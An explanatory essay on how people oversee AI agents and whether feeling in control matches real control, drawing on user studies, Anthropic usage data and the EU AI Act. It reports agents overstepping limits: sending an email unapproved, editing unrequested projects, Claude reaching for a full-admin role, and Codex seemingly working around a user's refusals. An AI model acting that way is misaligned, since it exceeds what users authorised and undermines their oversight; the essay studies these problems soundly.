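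| Reviewing and undoing | The result, and perhaps a log | Anything she can reverse | After the task | As much as she chooses to check |

People combine these designs. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, 52.3% check the result at the end and 50.5% set limits beforehand. Only 30.8% review changes step by step, and 40.2% let the agent run with little monitoring. Programmers can relax more easily than the handler because they can usually restore an earlier version of a file, while she can't recall a sent email.

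Permissions can limit an agent while the person attends to something else. One survey respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools for exactly this reason. The difficulty is that she has to foresee which actions will matter. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When participants could set rules in advance, they chose "ask" for most of them, which put off the decision until the agent wanted to act. (Their rules also blocked less overreach than approving each action did.)

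People find it easier to make rules about extreme cases. Of the practitioners, 98.1% were more willing to grant an agent permission if it could only read files, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights. But 58.9% would also never let an agent access email or other personal information, which is the first thing the handler's agent needs.

Approving a plan lets a person stop a bad approach before it does harm, but a plan can't show problems that arise later. In another experiment that Salerno and colleagues describe, 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when an early mistake might have spoiled every later step. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the plan before any consequential action, then asking again before any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope.

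Watching gives the person the most information, but she has to keep up with it. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skim or skip an agent's account of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee felt that following it too closely turned him from a user who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". A watcher also needs a reason to step in. The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) therefore included both visible failures, which make the need for human judgement explicit, and silent ones, which people have to look for unprompted. The handler knows she is needed if her agent stops with an error message, but she gets no alert if it refunds €40 instead of €400.

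Reviewing afterwards takes less attention, but it gives the handler control only over what she can still reverse. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* therefore suggests that agents should use drafts, trial runs and a recycle bin instead of final actions wherever the task allows. If her firm holds every reply in an outbox for an hour, she can review replies as if they were drafts without having to approve each one.

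### An email sent without asking

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, where it can read and write files and send messages. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students used it for five everyday tasks. Most had a little experience of tools that act on a user's behalf, but none had used an agent like this one. After each task they rated several things from 1 to 5, including how well the agent had succeeded, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

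| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students raised this concern in their comments, and 18 wanted a preview. They rated the email as requiring only slightly more supervision than the other tasks, and the difference wasn't reliable. They apparently wanted the agent to stop once, before sending the email, but felt little need to watch it more closely the rest of the time.

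The researchers call the students' reaction *delegation regret*, which a person feels when an agent competently does something she would not have authorised. One student thought the email was good given the information provided, but that sending it unchecked was risky. Eight students were also surprised to find that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without telling them, although the file was harmless and easy to delete.

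The evidence that students felt regret is weaker than the evidence that they wanted approval. Nobody asked students whether they regretted anything, so the finding depends on how the researchers interpreted their comments. A student could want a preview next time and still be content with what happened. Students also rated the email as the least successful task, so some of the lost trust may be due to its mediocre quality rather than the lack of authorisation. Each rating came from a single question, so it is sensitive to how students understood the wording, and nobody asked them how much control they felt.

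The researchers suspect that students reacted to the email because sending it was irreversible and visible to someone else. Their reason is that the assignment check had higher stakes but produced no such reaction. But in that task the agent only identified the right file, and the student would still have submitted it. The five tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of irreversibility, and everyone did them in the same order, with the email second. A better test would use one email and separately vary whether the student could recall it for ten minutes and whether it went to a professor or only to the student's own inbox.

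The do-or-decide answer explains the reaction well, since students had an acceptable result and still wished they had made the final decision. One had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but thought it should have waited for a person to review it because he might have wanted to add or remove something. That is a concern about the result, however, so someone who holds the results answer would also want a preview.

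### Who started it?

This student's objection complicates the finding by Adam and colleagues (2024) that people perceive more control when they start the delegation themselves than when the system starts it. He started the delegation, but that did not give him enough of a sense of control. The comparison is loose, because the experimenters assigned him the task and told him to use the agent. Still, the distinction between who starts the delegation is hard to apply to an agent, which receives one instruction and then chooses many actions that nobody mentioned.

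Suppose the handler asks her agent to answer a client whose parcel arrived damaged. It writes an apology and, because the client sounds upset, adds a €20 voucher. If Adam's finding carries over to parts of a task, she should feel less in control of the voucher, which the agent initiated, than of the apology, which came from her request, even if she would gladly have offered both. If the agent asked her first, the voucher would be her decision but still the agent's idea. An experiment could test whether approving an agent's suggestion gives people as much of a sense of control as having the idea themselves.

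### Joining in the plan and the execution

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether letting people correct an agent's plan or its actions leads them to trust it for good reasons. The study had 248 participants and used an agent built on GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. The agent handled six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. It first wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each step into one action.

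The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. Most people who could intervene did. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who oversaw actions, 114 changed at least one.

Participants' involvement had no significant effect on how much they trusted the agent. It also didn't improve the calibration of their trust, meaning how often they trusted good plans and distrusted flawed ones. Three of the agent's six plans were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan would be right half the time. Participants who could edit the plans were right 50% of the time, and those who couldn't were right 50% to 51% of the time, depending on the group. Among those who couldn't edit, 81% to 97% trusted each good plan, but only 3%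 to 21% distrusted each flawed one. He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because these were clearly organised and covered most of what the task required.

Involvement improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. In a currency exchange, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody who had to accept the plan got the right result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. The plan for setting an alarm was already correct, and editing lowered the share of right results from 89–95% to 75–82%. Overseeing the actions helped most with a trip to Japan, because people could replace an itinerary that didn't match the request. Still, only 22% to 23% of people who oversaw the actions got the trip right, compared with 3% to 6% of those who left the actions to the agent. Across all six tasks, the groups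 did not differ reliably.

The currency exchange also shows that approving each action can achieve little when the options are narrow. Participants who only oversaw the actions could correct individual steps but could not add the missing one, so at best they could make sure that one of the two transactions was right.

Participants who could edit plans felt less confident about the planning than those who left everything to the agent, and those who oversaw the actions felt less confident about the execution. Involvement in both stages was also more mentally demanding. Those involved saw the agent's mistakes up close, and nearly half of the results were wrong. But their lower confidence doesn't seem to reflect a more realistic view of the agent, because they didn't become better at judging which plans to trust.

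He and colleagues wanted to give users agency and control, but did not measure whether users felt they had them. Confidence is a poor substitute for that measure, because a person who edits a plan may feel that she has more say in the result but be less sure that it will be right. The participants' comments were mixed. One doubted that people needed to see the whole plan "as long as the job gets done", while another found the agent helpful but was nervous about leaving the success of every plan to AI.

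*The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance* (Qasemzadeh, 2026), a student project, suggests that people intervene differently when they receive more help. In the study, 160 people registered for exams by themselves, with a suggestion they could modify, or with a system that made a selection for them to accept or reject. They were about equally likely to intervene in all three versions, but with the system's help they overrode or rejected its choices instead of editing the details. With this help, they also finished faster and made fewer errors. The project recorded only behaviour, so it can't show whether rejecting a selection felt as much like being in control as making one.

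### What users do with the controls they have

The best records of how people oversee agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

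Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages). Anthropic concludes that as people learn, they move from approving every action to stepping in when something needs redirecting. That is plausible, but the figures compare people at different stages and can't show why their behavior differs. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been bolder from the start. If they also let Claude work for longer at a time, they have more opportunities to interrupt in each turn.

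In 32% of cases, people interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they wanted to take the next step themselves. So an interruption often lets a person contribute something, which a yes-or-no prompt doesn't. If contributing matters to the sense of control, as the experiments with stories and music suggest, someone who doesn't approve individual actions but interrupts now and then might feel more in control than someone who clicks "approve" all day. The usage data can't confirm this because they don't record how people felt.

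Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, thirteen times the rejection rate for actions. People may read plans more carefully, or they may find more to object to, since there are many reasonable ways to build a program but little reason to refuse a request to list the files in a folder. Approving 97% of requests would be sensible if that many were harmless.

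The approvals are still weak evidence of what people want. One practitioner in Salerno's study had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after a series of similar requests. Of those surveyed, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Another interviewee, who had three hours to deliver something, described reading none of the agent's work and shipping it once it passed a test. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. For the same reason, the growth of automatic approval may not reflect growing trust. Anthropic leans towards interpreting it as trust, but adds that some users may be changing a default setting that never suited them.

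By the summer of 2026, users were already starting a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission prompts switched off. In August, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, a second program checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

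In auto mode, a program decides whether to allow each of the agent's actions, but the user still chooses the mode and can interrupt. Users who used to read every approval prompt lose a regular look at what the agent is about to do, while those who clicked through without reading lose very little. Asking both groups how much in control they felt before and after the change would make it a natural experiment on the sense of control.

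### Two hundred approvals a day

The handler's agent might take 200 actions a day, most of them as dull as opening an order or checking the stock. If it asks before each one and she needs 10 seconds to answer, she spends

200 × 10 s = 2,000 s, or about 33 minutes.

The interruptions may bother her more than the total. Over an eight-hour day, she would have to stop about every two and a half minutes. One of Salerno's interviewees complained that having to click something every 10 seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

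Suppose that only ten of the 200 actions are irreversible. These are refunds to clients' bank accounts, since the outbox holds ordinary replies for an hour. If the agent asks only about the refunds, she spends

10 × 10 s = 100 s, or less than 2 minutes.

She could also still spend 33 minutes but review only ten refunds, giving each one 200 seconds, which is long enough to open the order and read the complaint. Ten such decisions seem more likely than 200 clicks to make her feel that she decides about refunds, but no one has yet run the experiment to test this.

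Ten in 200 may be a high estimate. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface appeared irreversible, which would be one or two a day for the handler. But Claude itself classified the actions, and nearly half were in software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to undo.

Asking only about irreversible actions also has a drawback. The handler never sees the other 190 unless she looks for them, and she can reverse a reply in the outbox only if she reads it within the hour. The students who found an unexpected schedule on their computers show that people can mind even a harmless action if the agent hides it. A short notice might have been enough for them and would have taken less of their attention than a request for approval.

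Someone also has to decide which actions belong on the list. A refund is always irreversible in the same way, but whether a sentence in an email commits the firm to something depends on the client and the case. In Salerno's survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. A list made in advance can't include unexpected requests, so the handler depends on the agent to notice that it should ask about them.

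### How the agent itself behaves

A user experiences whether an AI agent asks at the right moments, keeps to the task, tells her what it has done and stops when she tells it to. She is unlikely to feel more in control because the developer has published a document about how it wants its models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec.

Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. In Claude Code, Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. If the sense of control depends more on deciding what to do than on doing it, such a choice should strengthen it more than a permission prompt,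 because the user shapes what happens next. Questions can also be a nuisance, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary ones or stop at the wrong moments.

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than it was asked. One of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission created extra files and rewrote the project's introductory notes. In an example from Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control, but auto mode blocked it. People can hardly write permissions narrow enough to prevent all of this, so they depend on the agent to work out how much they want done.

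People also depend on the agent's own account of what it did. In Salerno's survey, 62.6% doubted whether agents were actually doing what they claimed, and 57.9% wanted a lasting record. One interviewee steps in whenever an agent claims to have made a change but doesn't show it. When the handler goes through the sent folder on Friday, she could answer most of her questions from a line such as "paid €40 to the client, order 1182, 10:14". If she doubts the agent, that line would have to come from the payment system.

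A user who refuses an AI agent's request may want it to stop or to find another way to do the task. Another interviewee used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. He refused several of its requests, and after a while it stopped asking and carried on working. It may have found an acceptable alternative, which is often what developers intend an agent to do when a user blocks one approach. He couldn't tell whether it had, and felt that it had worked around his refusals.

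Salerno and colleagues want agents to let people distinguish between refusing an action and refusing a whole approach. If the handler rejects a €40 refund and the agent sends the client a €40 voucher instead, it has followed her refusal as it interpreted it. She may have meant that the money should go back to the client's card in two parts, or that this client should get nothing at all, but a "deny" button alone doesn't let her specify which.

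## When feeling in control and being in control come apart

A handler who rejects a €40 refund proposed by her agent may feel that she has settled the matter, even if the agent then sends the client a voucher she would also have rejected. She has a sense of control but little outcome control, the actual ability to bring about the result she wants. She could also have outcome control without feeling in control. Each kind of control can be high or low, which gives four combinations, and all four can occur in the inbox.

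| | She feels in control | She doesn't feel in control |
|---|---|---|
| She can get the result she wants | She writes a refund notice herself, with the order open in front of her and time to check it | Her rules govern every refund the AI pays, but she wrote them months ago and rarely sees one |
| She can't get the result she wants | She approves drafts that promise delivery dates, can't see the stock list, and believes she is catching the mistakes | The IT department has locked the AI's rules, and she can only pass on clients' complaints about them |

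A person can get good results without having outcome control. The handler who can't see the stock list will have a perfect month if the AI happens to get every date right. A better test than her results is whether they change when she wants something different. If she decides that clients should get vouchers instead of money, vouchers go out if she writes the notices or the rules, but not if the IT department has locked them.

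### Feeling without influence

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, reported experiments in which people seemed overconfident about games of chance that had some features of games of skill. Clark and Wohl (2021) list the four features that produced this effect across her six studies: choice, involvement, competition and familiarity.

In one study, an experimenter sold lottery tickets to people at work, letting some choose their ticket and handing one to the others. *The Deployment of Personal Luck* reports that when asked later what they would sell their tickets for, the choosers wanted nearly 4.5 times as much as the others. In a study by Langer, some participants learned the details of their ticket over several days, while others got them all on the day they bought it. Langer then offered them a ticket in a different lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned the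 details gradually, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. Choosing a ticket or learning its details gradually doesn't change its odds of winning, so these people appear to have felt an influence they didn't have.

But a high price doesn't prove that someone expects to win. Klusowski and colleagues point out that Langer's tickets showed things like football players, so people who chose their ticket may have liked it more. They may also have dreaded giving up a ticket they had picked and then seeing it win. Kühberger and colleagues also tried four times to replicate Langer's result and a similar one, and failed each time, according to their 1995 article, quoted in the blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015).

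Klusowski and colleagues add a subtler objection, that people who choose can look more confident as a group even if choosing changed nobody's beliefs. Suppose 30 people in a group of 90 wrongly believe that the middle of three tickets is lucky. If everyone chooses, all 30 take the middle ticket and say their chances are good. If an experimenter hands out the tickets at random, only about ten of the 30 get it, so fewer people say their chances are good.

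Seventeen experiments with 10,825 participants found little sign of an illusion of control. In one, people who chose their lottery numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 out of 9 on average, compared with 5.45 for people who received random numbers. In another, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of 50 on their number.

These experiments asked people about their chances, but a person can feel that she had a say without expecting better odds. The experiments also don't rule out the illusion in other settings. Participants in Nakashima and Kumada's braking experiment felt considerable control over stops that the computer made, and people who steered with undisclosed help may have made a similar mistake. In those tasks, unlike with a lottery ticket, an action and a fitting result came close together. The same happens when the handler clicks "approve" and a reply goes out at once.

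In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a slider that was supposed to determine how popular the posts in their social media feed would be. One version of the slider only shuffled the posts. People who had this version were still more satisfied with their feed than people who had no slider, by about one point on a seven-point scale. When posts contradicted the setting, they found ways to explain why the posts fitted it.

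When a team that included Kristen Vaccaro repeated the test, the effect almost vanished. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 Americans browse a Twitter feed for a minute with a working slider, a fake one, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no setting. Satisfaction differed between groups by at most about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, partly because only about three in ten people with a slider used it. For those who did, the researchers estimated that the fake slider raised the chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and the working slider did no better.

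Hsu and colleagues suggest a reason for the larger effect in 2018. The earlier feed showed ten posts at a time, so moving the slider brought up new posts even when the slider was fake. If that explains the result, the fake slider wasn't a pure placebo, because people could use it to influence whether they saw new posts, though not how popular those posts were.

In follow-up experiments with 123 regular Twitter users, people who had a slider but left it alone reported more control than people without one, but not more satisfaction. Hsu and colleagues think that people who hadn't touched the slider may have taken "in control" to mean that they could act, while those who had used it took it to mean that they had changed the feed. A handler who has never tried her stop button can feel in control only in the first sense, and she would feel the same if the button didn't work.

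### How users rate conversations that may disempower them

In real use, people may give an AI more influence over their decisions than they notice. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to check 1.5 million conversations with the company's AI, Claude, for "disempowerment potential". This is the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs, value judgements that weren't really their own, or actions that didn't fit their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They were more common in personal matters such as relationships, where Claude sometimes wrote complete messages to romantic partners and users appeared to send them word for word.

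By this definition, delegating a message isn't disempowering if the message expresses what the person values. Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars now that GPS is available, is disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see things accurately or act on her values.

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up to interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to the average interaction. But ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". When users seemed to have adopted a false belief, ratings were still above average, perhaps because they didn't know the belief was false.

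A thumbs-up expresses approval, not necessarily a feeling of control. The low ratings after regret are also partly built in, because the tool looked for expressions of regret, among other signs. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that left more of the decision to them. Still, the ratings give developers reason to doubt approval as evidence of control. People can approve of an exchange while it weakens their influence, and they may object only if they later see the damage.

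### Influence without feeling

Eight months after the handler wrote her rules, they still determine which refunds the AI pays, and she opens the sent folder about once a month. If she lowers the limit for automatic refunds from €100 to €60, every refund above €60 waits for her. She has outcome control because the result changes when she changes what she wants. But nothing on an ordinary day makes her feel that control. When a client thanks her for a quick refund, she thinks of the refund as something the system did.

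This reaction is plausible because, in the experiments on agency, people showed the clearest signs of feeling they had caused an effect when it closely followed their own action. Her considered judgement may be more accurate. If a colleague asked whether she could make sure clients get the right refund, she might think for a moment and say yes. She lacks a sense of control altogether only if she has forgotten her rules or doubts that they still work.

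Rules like hers can fail to give a person real control even when the AI obeys them. Chiou and Lee describe two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the AI's actions respond to people's reasons. The handler set a €60 limit to prevent expensive mistakes, so an AI that paid €100 in two instalments of €50 would follow her rule but defeat its purpose. Tracing means that people can connect what the AI did with human oversight. A log entry such as "paid under your rule on late deliveries" would connect a refund to her rule, and might also remind her that the refund was partly her doing.

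Underestimating one's influence can do harm. If the handler sees refunds as the system's responsibility, she may leave a bad rule in place for months, although only she can change it. She may also take the task back because it no longer feels like hers, and then pay refunds more slowly and less accurately than the system did using her rules.

### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask when a person who supervises an AI can actually reduce the risk of harm. They argue that effective oversight requires four conditions.

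| Condition | What it requires | How the handler could fail to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The stop button takes effect only after the refunds have gone out |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that averts it | Without the stock list, a false delivery date looks the same to her as a true one |
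| Self-control | She can decide on an action and carry it out | By the fiftieth draft, she can't keep her mind on what she is reading |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to do the job properly | Her bonus depends on how many messages go out, so she would rather not find a fault |

Sterz and colleagues call a control like this stop button a "pseudo-option", because it only seems to give the person influence. Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing another, as the missing stock list shows. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the task. For example, checking a delivery date takes less knowledge than answering a legal threat.

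Some remedies strengthen one condition and weaken another. A firm might require the handler to explain in writing each time she overrides the AI. This could make her more attentive, but she might also let a doubtful draft through to avoid the paperwork. Seeing an AI's answer first can also bias a person's judgement, so the handler could decide on the amount of a refund before looking at the AI's figure. She could then spot a mistake more easily, but the AI would save her much less time.

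None of the four conditions requires a person to feel in control. The handler who rarely thinks about her rules may meet them all if she reviews those rules properly once a month. A handler who feels firmly in charge of her approvals may still lack the knowledge to judge them.

### How well do people oversee AI?

Many laws and guidelines depend on people being able to oversee AI systems. Sterz and colleagues summarise a critique by Ben Green, who analysed 41 policy documents from around the world. Green found that they called for limits on fully automated decisions and for human discretion in decisions made with AI. But he saw little evidence that people can reliably combine their judgement with an AI's to reach better decisions. People miss the system's errors and override it when it is right. Training them, or showing them how confident the system is, does not consistently help. A human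 overseer may then serve mainly to make a flawed system look legitimate. Green wants institutions to provide evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on oversight as a safeguard.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, because operators caught automated systems' errors in some studies. They accept that the arrangement is somewhat ironic, since organisations often introduce an AI to overcome the limits of human judgement and then ask the same people to check it.

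Over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's output when one shouldn't, can begin as sensible behaviour. If 199 of every 200 drafts are correct, the handler gains little from reading each one closely and may reasonably turn to other work. After months without a bad consequence, she may develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness" and stop checking drafts properly, even those that need it. People also accept AI work that is less reliable than this. In the 2025 experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, participants trusted flawed plans.

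*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with an AI did about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

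Much depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with. Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues illustrate this most clearly. They used the same procedure for different tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate in each.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

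Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's proposal, much as the handler does when she approves drafts. If she is worse than the AI at judging refunds, her decisions will probably be less accurate than if the AI decided alone, though they will be more accurate than if she worked without it.

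Human-AI combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text or images, where the average result was positive but not reliably different from zero. Explaining the AI's answer or stating its confidence did not significantly change how well the combinations did.

AI has become far more capable since mid-2023, so if the pattern still holds, giving a person the final say now reduces accuracy on more tasks. Later experiments suggest that the value of human involvement still depends on where the AI is weak. In the 2025 agent experiment, human involvement helped on some tasks and hurt on others. In Hosanagar and Ahn's 2026 study, sharing the writing with the AI worked better than only approving what it wrote, which fits the more favourable results for creative tasks. But both experiments used models that were already old, and neither measured how the AI would have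 done alone under the same conditions.

Measuring accuracy also requires a correct answer. A hotel review is either fake or genuine, but the right reply to a long-standing client's complaint depends partly on how generous the employee handling it wants to be. An AI that is better at predicting what most firms would offer could still leave that employee with less control over what the client gets.

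### Responsibility without influence

Someone can lose influence over a result and still have to answer for it. Sterz and colleagues consider a person morally responsible only if she has causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. By that standard, the handler isn't responsible for refunds she couldn't prevent because the stop button was useless. But her employer may still hold her responsible because she was in charge of the system, as may a client who sees her name at the bottom of the email.

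People may also accept responsibility for an outcome they are poorly prepared to influence. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on what makes drivers take back control from a self-driving system. In the first study, people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough of their surroundings to take over if something went wrong, even though respondents generally said they accepted responsibility when operating such a car.

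The article uses the philosopher Hans Jonas's distinction between legal responsibility, moral responsibility and a *sense* of responsibility, which involves thinking ahead about what one's actions may do to others. A handler who approves drafts without reading them may remain legally responsible for them, but she no longer thinks about how each reply will affect the client. Telling her that she is accountable doesn't give her the time or information to resume thinking about those effects.

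People don't seem to always mistake a nominal role for real influence. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with a meaningful choice, and they saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. The handler who can't see the stock list is more easily misled about her influence, because she does have a choice.

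### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these conditions into law. It requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act, while one that answers questions about deliveries probably isn't.

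EU law requires overseers to be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too readily (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar (*Article 14 human oversight*).

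These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them. For stand-alone high-risk systems, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

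The article mostly covers causal power and knowledge. It deals less well with over-reliance, because a person can know that she tends to trust a system too much and still do it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. Even a well-designed screen may not prevent over-reliance if an employer allows only five seconds for each case. The abilities listed in the article don't include feeling in control, so an overseer could have all of them and still feel powerless.

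### Should designers aim at the feeling?

A sense of control has some value in itself, if only because it seems to keep people calmer, as Miller's review suggested. It may also improve oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that motivating and satisfying work could make people more likely to have fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers in badly designed jobs may override a system just to feel "needed".

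In the driving study, drivers' sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control. This is a single result about intentions, and drivers might behave differently in an emergency, but designers can't assume that people who feel more in control will be readier to intervene, plausible as that seems.

The main argument against designing for the feeling of control is that the feeling can hide a loss of influence. A handler who is content with her approvals has no reason to ask for the stock list, and a firm that surveys her about control will find nothing wrong. If a working setting costs more to build, a company might even prefer one that only feels effective. Hsu and colleagues allow that deception may be justified in rare cases, such as when a platform ignores a request for more dieting videos from a user with an eating disorder, because the user might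 endorse the plan. That defence does not apply to a fake stop button for refunds, which would harm clients and the firm and leave the handler with the blame.

Designers can avoid much of this conflict by giving people influence first and then showing them its effects. Suppose the handler gets a note every Friday: "Twelve refunds waited for you this week because of your €60 limit." If the limit is working, the note reminds her of an influence she might not otherwise feel. If it has stopped working, the count falls to zero and she has a reason to investigate. The count would have to come from the payment system, not the AI.

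Designers could also test whether people's feeling of control depends on actually having control. They could tell participants that some controls in a trial version may not work, switch off the stop button for half the participants, and ask everyone how much in control they feel after using it. If both groups give the same ratings, the firm shouldn't treat high ratings from its own staff as evidence that they can stop the system.
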